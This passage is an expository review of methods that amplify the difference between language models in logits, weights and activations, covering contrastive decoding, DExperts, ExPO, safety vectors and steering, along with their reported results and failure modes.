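Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, carried the method over to diffusion models, which make an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step such a model gives a normal distribution for the slightly cleaner image. Tilting one normal distribution towards another gives a third, whose variance σ² satisfies

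1/σ² = (1 − λ)/σ₀² + λ/σ₁²

Above λ = 1 the first term is negative. If the aligned model's variance is twice the starting model's, the right-hand side reaches zero at λ = 2, and beyond that no valid distribution exists. Manujith and colleagues give this as a reason extrapolation can fail. But the two variances are equal in the set-up of their main theorem, so the variance stays the same at every λ and only the mean moves. Above λ = 1 they saw lower visual quality and odd artefacts. These probably have another cause, such as the mean moving to images that neither model has learned to clean up.

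Their numbers allow a direct comparison with retraining. Starting from a model aligned with a penalty of 2,000, they measured PickScore, a learned estimate of which image people would prefer, on 500 prompts:

| λ | Equivalent penalty | Amplified | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.2313 | 0.2313 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.2296 | 0.2314 |
| 4 | 500 | 0.2243 | 0.2273 |

Although the differences are small, the amplified model at λ = 4 scored well below all six retrained models, which had penalties from 500 to 10,000 and scored between 0.2273 and 0.2314. Doubling the difference lowered the score, but retraining at half the penalty did no harm, so amplification overshot sooner than retraining. Reducing the difference worked better. Manujith and colleagues applied λ = 0.25 to the over-optimised model trained at a penalty of 500 and recovered much of the detail and style of the model trained at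 2,000.

### Subtracting other models

Several related methods amplify the logit difference between a different pair of models, and together they illustrate most of what can go wrong in the logits.

Contrastive decoding, from Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, subtracts a small model, the "amateur", from a large one, the "expert". Small models are more prone to repeat themselves and drift off topic, so tokens that the expert likes much more than the amateur does should be better ones. The program searches for the text with the highest total of

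log p_expert(token) − log p_amateur(token)

This formula omits λ because λ is effectively infinite. Dividing z₀ + λ(z₁ − z₀) by λ leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged, and as λ grows the result approaches z₁ − z₀. When the method included a safeguard against implausible tokens, human raters preferred its continuations for coherence 2.6 times as often as those from ordinary sampling.

DExperts, from Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steers one model with the difference between two others. A base model writes the text, an expert fine-tuned on desirable text pulls it one way, and an anti-expert fine-tuned on undesirable text pushes it away:

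z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

The usual strengths are α = 2.0 for reducing toxicity and α = ±3.2 for changing sentiment. With GPT-2 Large as the base and α = 2.0, the average toxicity of the most toxic of 25 continuations fell from 0.527 to 0.314. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, rose from 25.5 to 32.4, but human raters judged the text to be as fluent as ordinary GPT-2's.

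Using a matched pair matters because the subtraction cancels whatever the two models have in common. Liu, Sap and colleagues trained one model on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. Text sampled directly from the positive model tended to turn into a film review. With neutral prompts, 80% of its outputs were positive, with a perplexity of 64. Adding the difference between the two models' logits to the base model's logits gave 94% positive text with a perplexity of 46, since both models were equally likely to write about films.

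They also tried reusing the base model as its own expert, which gives (1 + α)z − αz⁻. This is the alignment formula with the toxic model as the starting point, the ordinary model as the endpoint and λ = 3. It still reduced toxicity, to 0.352, but perplexity rose to 52 and the text became less varied. For sentiment, moving away from the negative model was much less effective, producing positive continuations from negative prompts 4% of the time, compared with 36% for the full pair.

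Proxy-tuning gives a large model the effect of alignment training that only a small model has received. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) uses

z_large + (z_small, tuned − z_small)

with the difference added once. The small pair was Llama 2 7B and its chat version, and the large models were bigger untuned members of the same family. Rearranging the terms gives z_small, tuned + (z_large − z_small), which is a small chat model plus a contrastive-decoding difference for scale. The method needs all the models to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes that restriction by combining predictions for bytes instead of tokens. Its researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B with the difference between two 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, and the combination consistently beat both the untuned Llama and the small tuned model. A difference learned by one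 model can therefore be useful to another from a different family, at least at a dose of 1.

Classifier-free guidance needs only one model. It runs the model with and without a prompt *c* and amplifies the effect of the prompt:

log p(token) + γ(log p(token | c) − log p(token))

At γ = 1 this is ordinary generation, so γ is a λ with the unprompted model as the starting point. Guidance means using a value above 1. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues brought the idea over from image generation in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023). They report gains comparable to doubling the model's size across question answering, reasoning, code and translation, and human raters preferred a guided assistant to the unguided one 75% of the time. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) applies the same formula to system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a chat model, and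 adds the safeguard from contrastive decoding.

### The rare-token problem

That safeguard is there because ratios are least trustworthy where probabilities are smallest. Suppose the starting model gives some irrelevant token a probability of one in a million, and the aligned model gives it one in ten thousand. In the aligned model the token is still too rare to notice. But the ratio is 100, and each unit of λ multiplies its odds by 100 again. If the other tokens stay as they were and the same opportunity arises at every step of a 200-token response, the figures are:

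| λ | Probability at each step | Chance of at least one in 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 86% |
| 3 | 50% | practically certain |
| 4 | 99% | practically certain |

A flaw that spoils one response in fifty at λ = 1 spoils most responses at λ = 2. A real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, so a few with inflated ratios at each step are enough to spoil a response.

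Ordinary training doesn't prevent this. Raising the token's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand adds less than 0.0004 to the KL divergence at that step and takes almost no probability from the tokens that matter. Because the change barely affects the training objective, the ratios of rare tokens can take almost any value.

Common tokens, by contrast, can have only small positive log-ratios. Since no probability can exceed 1, a token's log-ratio is at most −log p₀. This limit is 0.01 for a token with a starting probability of 0.99 and 13.8 for a one-in-a-million token. The largest log-ratios therefore tend to belong to tokens that had almost no probability under the starting model, whether or not the training objective favored them.

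Li and colleagues found that choosing tokens by contrast alone can favor implausible tokens and reject obvious ones. In a passage about Barack Obama's birth, where a sensible next token was "1961", the token with the highest contrast in the whole vocabulary was "NetMessage", a fragment of computer code. The expert gave it a probability of 3 in a billion and the amateur 8 in a hundred trillion, a ratio of nearly 40,000. Contrast alone would also have left the word "unicorn" unfinished, because both models predicted its second half with a probability of about 0.99 once they had seen the first half, giving it a contrast of only 0.0006.

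### The plausibility cut-off

Their remedy is to let the difference choose only among tokens that the expert already considers plausible. A token stays in the running if

p_expert(token) ≥ 0.1 · (the highest probability the expert gives any token)

When the expert is unsure, many tokens pass the test and the contrast can affect which one is chosen, but when the expert is nearly certain, as with "unicorn", only one token passes and the contrast has no effect. In the worked example above, the rare token has a probability of one in ten thousand, so it fails the test whenever the leading token has a probability above 0.1%, and its ratio then doesn't matter.

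Li and colleagues tested the cut-off by removing it, using GPT-2 XL as the expert. MAUVE, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely a body of text resembles human writing, fell from 0.92 to 0.01, and perplexity rose from about 18 to about 200,000. The diversity score rose to a perfect 1.0 because a string of random rare tokens never repeats itself, so tuning the method on diversity alone would have selected the version without the cut-off.

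Filtering out unlikely tokens gives much less protection after amplification than before it, because amplification can make a rare token likely. DExperts filters first, using the base model's probabilities before adding the difference, so a token outside the base model's shortlist cannot be chosen. Liu and colleagues' algorithm for decoding-time realignment has no cut-off before the logits are combined. Their Zephyr examples kept only the 50 most likely tokens, presumably after the combination, and the text at λ = 10 was still incoherent.

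For an alignment difference, either the starting model or the aligned model can be used as the filter. Filtering with the starting model is safer for keeping the text fluent, but it would block any new phrase that alignment training taught the model to use. Filtering with the aligned model would let such phrases through, along with any implausible token that training had already made fairly common. With either filter, the output is no longer the exact tilt, so it corresponds less closely to using a weaker KL penalty. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* also notes that the cut-off used in guidance departs from the method's probabilistic interpretation but works well in practice.

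### Extrapolating to a larger model

The cut-off removes absurd tokens, but amplification can also choose badly among sensible ones. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, explain how. They study a later form of contrastive decoding, in which the program subtracts only part of the amateur's logits:

z_expert − z_amateur / T

Here T is a temperature, and a higher T means subtracting less. They prove that if T is above 1 and each token's logit is linear in the logarithm of model size, this formula gives the logits of a hypothetical larger model, with every logit scaled down by the same constant factor. The scaling only makes the choice of token more random.

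Their result fits the notation for alignment differences. Dividing out the constant leaves z_amateur + λ(z_expert − z_amateur), with λ = T/(T − 1). The same λ gives the size of the hypothetical model, since on a logarithmic scale it lies λ times as far from the amateur as the expert does. For one pair they used, Pythia models with 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, the temperatures they tried work out as follows:

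| T | λ | Size of the hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | about 11 billion |
| 4 | 1.3 | 32 billion |
| 2 | 2 | 680 billion |
| 1.33 | 4 | 6.6 quadrillion |
| 1 | infinite | no finite size |

Even using a multiple of 4 here means assuming that a trend measured up to 6.9 billion parameters continues up to models a million times larger.

The straight line fails first for obvious answers. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a question's clues point to bees. The small model already gives "Bees" a high score, so the large model can raise it only slightly. "Invertebrates" is a rarer word that gets a very low score from the small model and a much higher one from the large model, so its score rises steeply. Suppose the logit for "Bees" goes from 8 to 9 and that for "Invertebrates" from 1 to 6. The large model still scores "Bees" well above "Invertebrates". But the two lines cross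 at λ = 1.75, and above that value the amplified model ranks "Invertebrates" first, which is wrong because many invertebrates do not match the clues. Chang and colleagues call this obvious blindness. The plausibility cut-off can miss it, since the large model may give both words enough probability to pass, and a cut-off strict enough to catch every such case would leave the text with very little variety.

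Amplifying an alignment difference can cause the same error. If the starting model already gives a good answer most of the time, alignment training cannot raise that answer's probability much, but it can happen to raise the probability of a less common answer a great deal. With enough amplification, the less common answer becomes more likely than the good one.

Chang and colleagues use the theory to explain several earlier findings. The best temperature varies between tasks because the straight line holds further for some than for others. A very small amateur usually works better because two distant points fix a line more reliably, and because a weaker model is less likely to predict the obvious answers. But Li and colleagues found that an amateur that only counted three-word sequences made too many unrelated mistakes to be useful. Both models should also come from the same family. If their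 training data differed, the subtraction would exaggerate that difference as if it were part of the trend. For example, an amateur that mentioned Biden far more often than the expert did would push the output towards Trump, whatever the facts.

Their own method replaces the line with a curve that levels off. They fit the curve to the probabilities that models of several sizes give each token, then train the amateur so that the usual subtraction gives the curve's limit. The curve improves on the line mainly when the answers are easy, as obvious blindness would predict. On QASC, a set of science questions, perplexity on the correct answer was 7.74 for the line and 7.77 for the curve when the prompt contained only the question. When the prompt also supplied the relevant facts, which made the answers easier, perplexity was 5.69 for the line and 5.02 for the curve. Each method used its own best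 temperature for each task.

The same approach might work for alignment, using checkpoints saved during preference training instead of models of different sizes. Chang and colleagues mention the amount of preference data as a possible axis for such a curve, but are unsure whether an exponential shape would fit models trained with RLHF.

### How fast the cost grows

When a cut-off is in place, quality declines gradually as the strength increases. Liu, Sap and colleagues varied α from −3.4 to 3.4 for sentiment and from 1.0 to 2.2 for toxicity, and in both cases control traded off smoothly against fluency, with no sudden collapse. They chose 3.2 for sentiment because larger values gave a smaller gain in sentiment control for the same loss of fluency. That choice depends on how much fluency one is willing to lose, so someone writing advertising copy might reasonably choose a different strength.

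The acceptable strength also depends on the set-up. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, reran DExperts on the smallest GPT-2 model with the original expert and anti-expert. At α = 2.0 the text was repetitive and unnatural, so they lowered the strength to 1.5 and added a separate penalty on repetition. Their formula has no base-model cut-off, and if they ran without one, that may partly explain why they needed a lower strength. At 1.5, no continuation on their standard toxicity test scored as toxic, compared with about 4% from plain GPT-2. On prompts designed to draw out implicit prejudice, which avoids slurs and open abuse, 1.5% of continuations still scored as toxic. They also found that DExperts took ten times as long as the base model, 2 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2, whereas the original researchers had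 reported two to three times as long.

The clearest recent peak comes from a method without a second model. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, count which tokens are typical of a target style in labelled texts. At each step they take the model's 100 most likely tokens, pick the half most typical of the target, and add a constant δ to their logits. Since every favoured token gets the same δ, no token can gain more than a factor of e^δ in its odds against the rest, however extreme its statistics are. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote news articles for elementary, intermediate or advanced readers, and GPT-4o judged which level each result matched:

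| δ | Factor on the odds of favoured tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 64.7% |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 84.5% |
| 2.0 | 7.4 | lower than at 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 12.2 | lower again |

Here the target score itself rises and then falls. A larger δ always makes the favoured tokens more likely at a given step, but GPT-4o judged the reading level of the whole text, and An and colleagues attribute the decline to a loss of fluency and coherence that made the level less clear. The decline was gradual, which fits a method that caps each token's gain and is limited to the 100 most likely candidates. They tested only four strengths on one dataset, so the true peak could lie anywhere between 1.0 and 2.0.

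The direction of the bias mattered at least as much as its size. When An and colleagues kept δ fixed but shuffled the token scores, accuracy fell by 28 to 46 percentage points, depending on the reading level. When they asked for elementary text but used the scores for advanced text, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 9.5%.

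## Amplifying the difference in weights

A program that amplifies logits can first discard implausible tokens. Amplification in the weights can't use this filter, because the new weights are computed before the model generates anything. A researcher can choose only which two models to subtract and how much of the difference to add.

### Task vectors

The technique grew out of task arithmetic, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. A task vector is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the pre-trained model it came from. Adding it to the pre-trained model improves performance on the task. Subtracting it makes performance worse, which is useful if the "task" is writing toxic text. To combine several skills, Ilharco and colleagues added up the task vectors and multiplied the sum by a single scaling coefficient:

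θ = θ_pre + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

They tried 21 values of λ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. A separate coefficient for each task might have worked better, but eight tasks would have meant trying about 38 billion combinations.

None of these values is above 1, but the coefficient alone is a poor guide to how far the weights move, because a sum of vectors can still move them a long way. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that addition works best when the task vectors are roughly orthogonal, meaning that they point in unrelated directions. Nine orthogonal vectors of equal length, added at λ = 0.5, move the weights 1.5 times as far as any one of the fine-tuning runs did.

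### The argument for going past 1

ExPO applies the same arithmetic to a single alignment difference and uses multiples above 1. Zheng and colleagues posted five versions of the paper between April 2024 and May 2025, and the final one makes a slightly different argument from the early ones. Instead of starting from the slope at the aligned model, it draws a straight line from the starting model:

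ω(θ₀ + λΔθ) ≈ ω(θ₀) + λ∇ω(θ₀)·Δθ

Here ω is the quality of the model's alignment, which the early versions wrote as Ω. At λ = 1 the last term is simply the improvement that training produced, ω(θ₁) − ω(θ₀). Substituting this gives

ω(θ₁ + αΔθ) ≈ ω(θ₁) + α(ω(θ₁) − ω(θ₀))

On this approximation, an extra dose of 0.3 adds 30% of the improvement from training. The new argument has the advantage that a developer can measure that improvement, but the line must now stay straight from the starting model to a point beyond the aligned one. As evidence, Zheng and colleagues cite their blends of SFT and aligned models, whose reward rises steadily with λ. But reward could rise all the way to λ = 1 and already be flattening there.

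Both versions rest on the same two premises: quality is still rising at the aligned model, and the step is small. If a small dose helps and a larger one hurts, the first premise was true and the second fails at the peak, since a straight line with a positive slope has no peak. Adding a term for curvature gives

change in quality ≈ gα − cα²/2

where g is the slope at the aligned model and c is how sharply quality bends downwards. The peak is at α = g/c. More training usually lowers this value, because it leaves less slope and makes each unit of α a longer step.

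### Twelve public models

Zheng and colleagues applied ExPO to twelve open models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. The models' developers had trained them with DPO, several rounds of DPO, or reinforcement learning on freshly generated answers. For each model, the researchers tried adding between 0.1 and 0.5 times the difference in weights. They used a reward model to score the answers to 1,000 instructions and kept the amount with the highest average score.

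They then tested the chosen models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's answers. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers, rose for all twelve models by between 0.3 and 4.5 percentage points, averaging 2.1. The largest gain was for Tulu 2 70B, from 21.2% to 25.7%. Without the correction the average gain was 4.4 points, so about half of it came from the length bias. MT-Bench scores also rose for every model, but for eight of the twelve the gain was below 0.1 on a ten-point scale. The largest MT-Bench gain was 0.37, down from 0.66 in an earlier version of the paper.

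These results show each model only at the best dose found, so they don't show how scores change with dose. An earlier version of the paper lists those doses, which give some idea of where the scores peaked. Seven of the twelve models did best at 0.5, the largest value tried, so their scores might have kept rising beyond it. One, Zephyr-7B-beta, did best at 0.1, the smallest. The doses were chosen by reward model score, and users might prefer higher or lower ones.

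Zheng and colleagues also ran the amplified models on standard tests. All twelve improved on TruthfulQA, which checks for common misconceptions, but only six improved on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the other six declined. The Llama 3 8B model with the largest MT-Bench gain fell from 67.3% to 59.6% on GSM8K, while Zephyr-7B-alpha rose from 14.0% to 28.3%. In most cases amplification extended the change that alignment training had already made, whether that change had raised or lowered the score.

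### Stopping training early

The more informative experiment varied the amount of training. Zheng and colleagues trained copies of one SFT model with DPO on different fractions of UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs. They then searched for the best amount of amplification for each resulting model. The rewards below are averages on the 1,000 development instructions, and the win rates are length-controlled.

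| Share of training | Best extra dose α | Reward, before → after | Average length, before → after | AlpacaEval win rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 3.13 → 4.79 | not reported | not reported |
| 10% | 8 | 3.59 → 5.82 | 262 → 541 | 10.4% → 16.3% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 4.37 → 6.08 | 294 → 567 | 12.9% → 21.3% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 5.30 → 5.80 | 407 → 594 | 14.6% → 16.6% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 5.66 → 5.81 | not reported | 17.3% → 20.2% |

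The best model came from amplifying one that had received only 20% of the training. It beat the fully trained model even when that model was amplified by its own best amount. Training the 20% model and searching for the best amount took about 3 GPU hours, compared with 12 for the full training run. The same reward model was used to choose the amounts and to score the results, which would favor the amplified models, but the 20% model also ranked first on AlpacaEval, which uses a different judge.

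Much of the change from amplification was added length. At 10% and 20%, the answers roughly doubled in length at the best dose. At 40%, they grew by 46%, but reward rose much less, and increasing α from 0.5 to 0.6 brought no further improvement. At doses well past the best one, Zheng and colleagues saw reward fall sharply and responses become abnormally long. Some responses were gibberish, and some never ended.

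The size of the gains gives a rough test of the straight-line argument. On the AlpacaEval instructions, 10% of the training raised the average reward by 0.55, so a straight line predicts that a dose of 8 would add 4.4. It added 2.6, or 59% of the prediction. For the 20%, 40% and full runs, the figures were 70%, 83% and 44%. If the gain followed a parabola, it would be exactly half the straight-line prediction at its peak. Three of the four runs did better than that, which suggests that quality can stay fairly close to the line for some distance and then drop steeply. This makes overshoot harder to predict, since results at doses just below the peak may look good.

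The best multiples range from 26 down to 1.3, but the distances they produce vary less. Multiplying each one by the share of training completed gives 1.3, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 1.3 full training runs. These figures are approximate because weights do not move at a constant speed. They suggest that the limit depends on how far the model ends up from its starting point, and that a multiple of 9 can be safe if the difference is small.

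### Why more training made a worse direction

The highest reward a run can reach depends on both how far and in which direction training moves the weights. If training only moved the weights further along one line, every run could reach the same best point with the right amount of amplification, so distance alone would not explain why the 20% model ended up best. Zheng and colleagues tested what makes the direction worse by changing one thing at a time in the 20% run.

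| Change to the 20% run | Reward before | Best α | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.37 | 2.5 | 6.08 |
| Two passes through the data | 4.93 | 0.3 | 5.06 |
| Three passes | 4.47 | none helped | – |
| Double the learning rate | 5.20 | 0.5 | 5.54 |
| Four times the learning rate | 5.33 | 0.4 | 5.52 |
| AdaGrad optimizer | 3.42 | 15 | 6.25 |
| RMSprop optimizer | 4.88 | 0.4 | 5.08 |
| Pairs with the largest length gap first | 5.05 | 0.4 | 5.11 |

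The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and the optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. The two models with the lowest rewards before amplification had the highest rewards after it, so a developer who amplified only the model with the highest initial reward would have missed the best results.

Zheng and colleagues attribute much of this to length bias. In UltraFeedback the preferred answers are longer on average, 319 tokens against 277, so a model can improve its score by writing more. To exaggerate the bias, they trained on the pairs with the largest length gaps first. With 20% of the training, this produced answers of 748 tokens on average and a higher reward than ordinary training did. But amplification then added only 0.06 to the reward while lengthening the answers to 875 tokens. With 40% of the training, even amplifying by 0.1 did not help. Training had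 already gained most of the reward available from longer answers, and amplification mainly made them longer still.

Repeating the data appears to do harm of its own. Two passes through 20% of the pairs take as many steps as one pass through 40%, but the best reward after amplification was 5.06 for the repeated data and 5.80 for the fresh data. The second pass presumably taught the model more about those particular pairs and less about what people prefer. The 5% run lasted only about 24 steps, and a weight difference from so few batches probably contains a lot of noise, which a dose of 25 would multiply. The 20% run may have had enough data to average out the noise without yet teaching the model to pad its answers.

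Rewards rose from one training pass to two and fell from two to three. For the model trained on three passes, quality was therefore probably no longer rising when training stopped, so the first premise failed. This explanation fits the rewards better than the one Zheng and colleagues suggest, which is that the difference had become too large for the straight line to hold.

Amplification does not require preference data or DPO. The researchers also tried it with seven other alignment algorithms, each on a Mistral and a Llama 3 model. In 13 of the 14 cases, they found an amount of amplification that raised the reward, with gains from 0.02 to 0.71.

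### Pairs of models that failed

ExPO usually failed when Zheng and colleagues took the pre-trained model as the starting point and the SFT model as the endpoint. Some of the amplified models could not end their answers or inserted formatting markers mid-answer. SFT changes a model far more than preference training does. In one version of Zephyr, the size of the weight change was 0.988 during SFT and 0.036 during DPO, so adding 10% of the SFT difference moves the weights almost three times as far as the whole of DPO did. SFT also teaches the model the format of a conversation, including when to stop, and amplifying that too much can easily break the model.

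Others have had more success with the same kind of pair. In *Extrapolation Merging*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four base models on 52,000 instructions and added extra doses of 0.1 to 0.5. For seven of eight fine-tuned checkpoints, at least one dose raised the average score on a set of benchmarks. The disagreement may arise because many of their benchmarks are multiple-choice, where a model that has trouble ending its answers can still pick the right letter.

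A gain in the average can also come from a single benchmark. For one checkpoint of Qwen2-7B, a dose of 0.5 raised the average over five benchmarks from 67.6 to 70.9. The whole gain came from GSM8K, which rose from 41.6 to 58.3, and the changes on the other four cancelled out. Lin and colleagues also chose the doses using the benchmarks they report, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new tests.

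Their clearest evidence is about the first premise. Where fine-tuning had improved a benchmark score, increasing the amplification raised it further and then lowered it. For Llama 3 8B, the gain at the peak was 5.5 points on HumanEval, a programming test, but only 1 point on GSM8K, a mathematics test. Where fine-tuning had lowered a score, as it did for a small Gemma model on GSM8K, amplification only lowered it further. With the same difference in weights, scores can therefore peak above λ = 1 for programming but not for mathematics.

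In a third kind of failure, the amount of training was moderate in principle, but the model had specialised too much. Storm-7B had been through three rounds of DPO, and adding only another 0.1 times the weight difference made it collapse. Zheng and colleagues think it had overfitted to the reward model used in those rounds.

An earlier version of their paper also tried pairs in which neither model was trained from the other. When the two models were built on different pre-trained bases, the amplified model collapsed. A network's neurons have no fixed order, so swapping two of them, along with all their connections, changes the weights a great deal but leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The difference between two bases' weights is mostly accidental in this way, and amplifying it destroys the structure of both models.

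Amplifying the difference between two models aligned separately from the same base did not cause collapse, but it brought no gain either. If training added δ₁ to the base weights for one model and δ₂ for the other, their difference is δ₂ − δ₁. Amplifying it adds more of the second alignment while removing some of the first, and there is no particular reason to expect that combination to improve the model.

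Researchers can design a pair of models to isolate a behaviour in the difference between their weights. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* makes two small fine-tuned models from the same start, one with a desired behaviour and one with its opposite, and subtracts the second from the first. As in DExperts, whatever the two models share cancels out. The researchers used the resulting direction to reduce sycophancy. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, apply a similar subtraction to models trained on contrasting styles and scale the result to control how strong the style is.

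A different base is also less of a problem when the difference is only added to it. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) add the weight changes from fine-tuning one version of a model to another version, and find this a viable way to reduce training. They compute the difference within a single version, so it doesn't include the mismatch between bases, and scaling it up can't amplify that mismatch.

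### Starting from a later checkpoint

When training has changed a model a great deal, Zheng and colleagues suggest using intermediate checkpoints. The difference between two late checkpoints is smaller than the full difference from the starting model, and it points in the direction the model was moving most recently.

Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EpiCoDe* with ordinary fine-tuning on law, mathematics and logic questions. They saved each model after one and two passes through the data, then extrapolated from the first checkpoint through the second. They repeated every run with ten random seeds and used separate validation questions to choose how far to extrapolate, so their figures are more reliable than most in this area. Across four models, the average gains were between 0.68 and 1.09 percentage points, and extrapolation improved 102 of the 120 runs. For DeepSeek 7B on mathematics,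 it helped in only six of ten runs, and average accuracy fell slightly. On the law questions, the three models already strong in Chinese gained more than a point on the third of questions that needed the longest reasoning, and almost nothing on the easiest third.

The researchers then amplified a second time, in the logits, using the difference between the extrapolated model and the fine-tuned one. This raised the average gains to between 1.03 and 3.85 points, and all but three of the 120 runs improved.

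Their explanation is that the two models make similar mistakes. Suppose the stronger model's logits have a typical error of ε and the weaker model's an error of kε, where k is above 1. If the errors always point the same way, adding κ times the difference reduces the typical error to

(1 − κ(k − 1)) · ε

If the errors are independent, the error grows to

√((1 + κ)² + κ²k²) · ε

With κ = 0.5 and k = 1.5, the first case cuts the error by a quarter and the second increases it by 68%. Results from other pairings are consistent with this. When Tao and colleagues subtracted the original model instead of the fine-tuned one, accuracy often fell below that of plain fine-tuning, especially in mathematics. This may also be a reason to keep the weight step small, since a distant extrapolated model would share fewer errors with the model it came from.

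### Combining extrapolation with merging

Merging averages the weights of several models trained from the same base. It tends to be safe but unambitious, as the result usually performs somewhere between its parents. Lin, Xu and colleagues extrapolate two checkpoints first and then merge them. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the two checkpoints' differences from the base, the result is

θ_base + β(1 + α₁)Δ₁ + (1 − β)(1 + α₂)Δ₂

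Averaging shrinks whatever is peculiar to one checkpoint and keeps what the checkpoints share, so a merged model might tolerate more extrapolation than either original. The best merged models scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher on average than the best single extrapolation, a small advantage given that nine values of β were tried on the test benchmarks themselves. But for Qwen1.5-14B, extrapolation had lowered one checkpoint's HumanEval score from 64.0 to 60.4, and merging raised it to 64.6.

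*PEO* (2025) trains a separate model for each preference objective, merges the models into a generalist, and then adds each model's alignment difference, scaled by its own coefficient. A developer can then use a small coefficient for an objective that is close to its peak and a larger one for an objective that still has room to improve. This requires searching over several coefficients, while ExPO has only one.

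### Safety vectors

Fine-tuning a safe model on new data can weaken its refusals. Some developers try to restore them by adding a safety vector, which is the weights of a safe model minus those of an unsafe one. Because removing safety training is much easier than creating it, *LSSF* (2026) fine-tunes the safe model on harmful questions with compliant answers, then reverses the sign of the weight change to get the safety vector. It adds only the vector's low-rank part, a limited number of directions within each weight matrix, to the model that needs repair.

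A company that lets customers fine-tune its models may have to use one repair strength for everyone, even though some customers bring harmless data and others bring malicious data. This makes it hard to choose how much to add. *TRACE* (2026) reports the effect of raising the strength of RESTA, a method that adds a safety vector. The safety rate of the malicious customer's model rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, which is still far from perfect, while the harmless customer's model fell from 50.4% accuracy on its task to 6.3%.

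A vector learned from harmful answers probably contains more than safety, and with a large coefficient its other contents interfere with the customer's task. TRACE learns its repair from the course of training and needs no search for a coefficient. In the same comparison, it reached a safety rate of 99.7% while keeping accuracy at 50.4%, so the earlier trade-off came from the vector and its scaling and was not necessary for safety.

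*EnchTable* (2025) tries to make the straight-line premise hold by constraining the harmful fine-tuning so that the model's outputs change almost linearly with its weights. This should give a purer vector that scales more predictably. The paper also adjusts the vector's size when adding it to another model, according to how much it interferes with what that model has learned.

### A different dose for each part of the model

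ExPO uses the same α for every weight, which Zheng and colleagues name as a limitation. Some layers may have moved too little during training and others too far, in which case the best single α is a compromise between them. In work on task vectors, *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) scales each block of weights separately, which lets the model move in directions that a single coefficient doesn't allow.

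*Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, by Noël, makes the most specific proposal for how far the weights can safely be changed, and its method needs no second model. Any weight matrix can be split into components ordered by strength, and Noël rescales the strongest component of one matrix in one layer. This controlled sycophancy in ten of the eleven models tested, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters. The more Noël weakened the component, the less often the model sided with the user in forced-choice questions. Strengthening it produced sycophancy on neutral prompts.

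Noël also estimates the limit in advance. The edit should stay small, with

|α| ≪ 1/SNR

where SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio computed from the layer's weights alone. A layer in which one component stands out strongly therefore gets a smaller dose. Pushing harder kept reducing sycophancy, but the model's other abilities declined nonlinearly. On one small Gemma model, a moderate edit reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning at the same time.

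## How steering strength changes the output

Amplifying a weight difference produces a new model for each strength, whereas researchers can change the strength of steering without rebuilding the model. They therefore often test dozens of strengths, and a theory predicts the shapes of several of the curves that show how the output changes with strength.

### Building and adding the vector

A difference-of-means vector needs one set of texts that show a trait and another that does not. Taimeskhanov and colleagues get the first set by asking Gemma 3 12B to define a trait, such as joy, and then write first-person sentences that unmistakably display it. The second set is either "contrastive", where Gemma writes about the opposite trait, or "random", where the model they plan to steer writes freely from an empty prompt.

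They average the activations over the tokens in each text, then average over each set and subtract one set's average from the other's. To steer, they add s·v at the chosen layer to every token position in the prompt. Many researchers call this method contrastive activation addition (CAA).

### A model simple enough to solve

A full transformer is too complicated for exact results about *s*, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simpler model. They divide the vocabulary into groups of equal size, one for each concept, and assume that every context contains tokens from only one concept. A token *z* then has two probabilities: a_z after a context from its own concept and a smaller b_z after any other. The model has no layers. Each context has its own freely adjustable vector *h*, which a matrix W turns into logits. They also assume that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in the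 data perfectly.

Real contexts mix concepts, and a trait like honesty does not correspond to a fixed list of words, as the researchers acknowledge. What they gain is an exact formula. Adding s·v to *h* adds s·Wv to the logits, and Wv is the average of the logits after the positive contexts minus their average after the negative ones. With perfect training, logits are log-probabilities plus a constant, so the relevant quantity for each token is

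M(z) = average log p(z) after positive contexts − average log p(z) after negative contexts

The paper calls M the token's log-odds. Steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(s·M) and then rescales:

p_s(z) = p₀(z) · exp(s·M(z)) / Z(s)

This is exponential tilting again, with M in place of the implied reward. M is positive for tokens of the target concept, where it equals log(a_z/b_z), and zero or negative for all other tokens.

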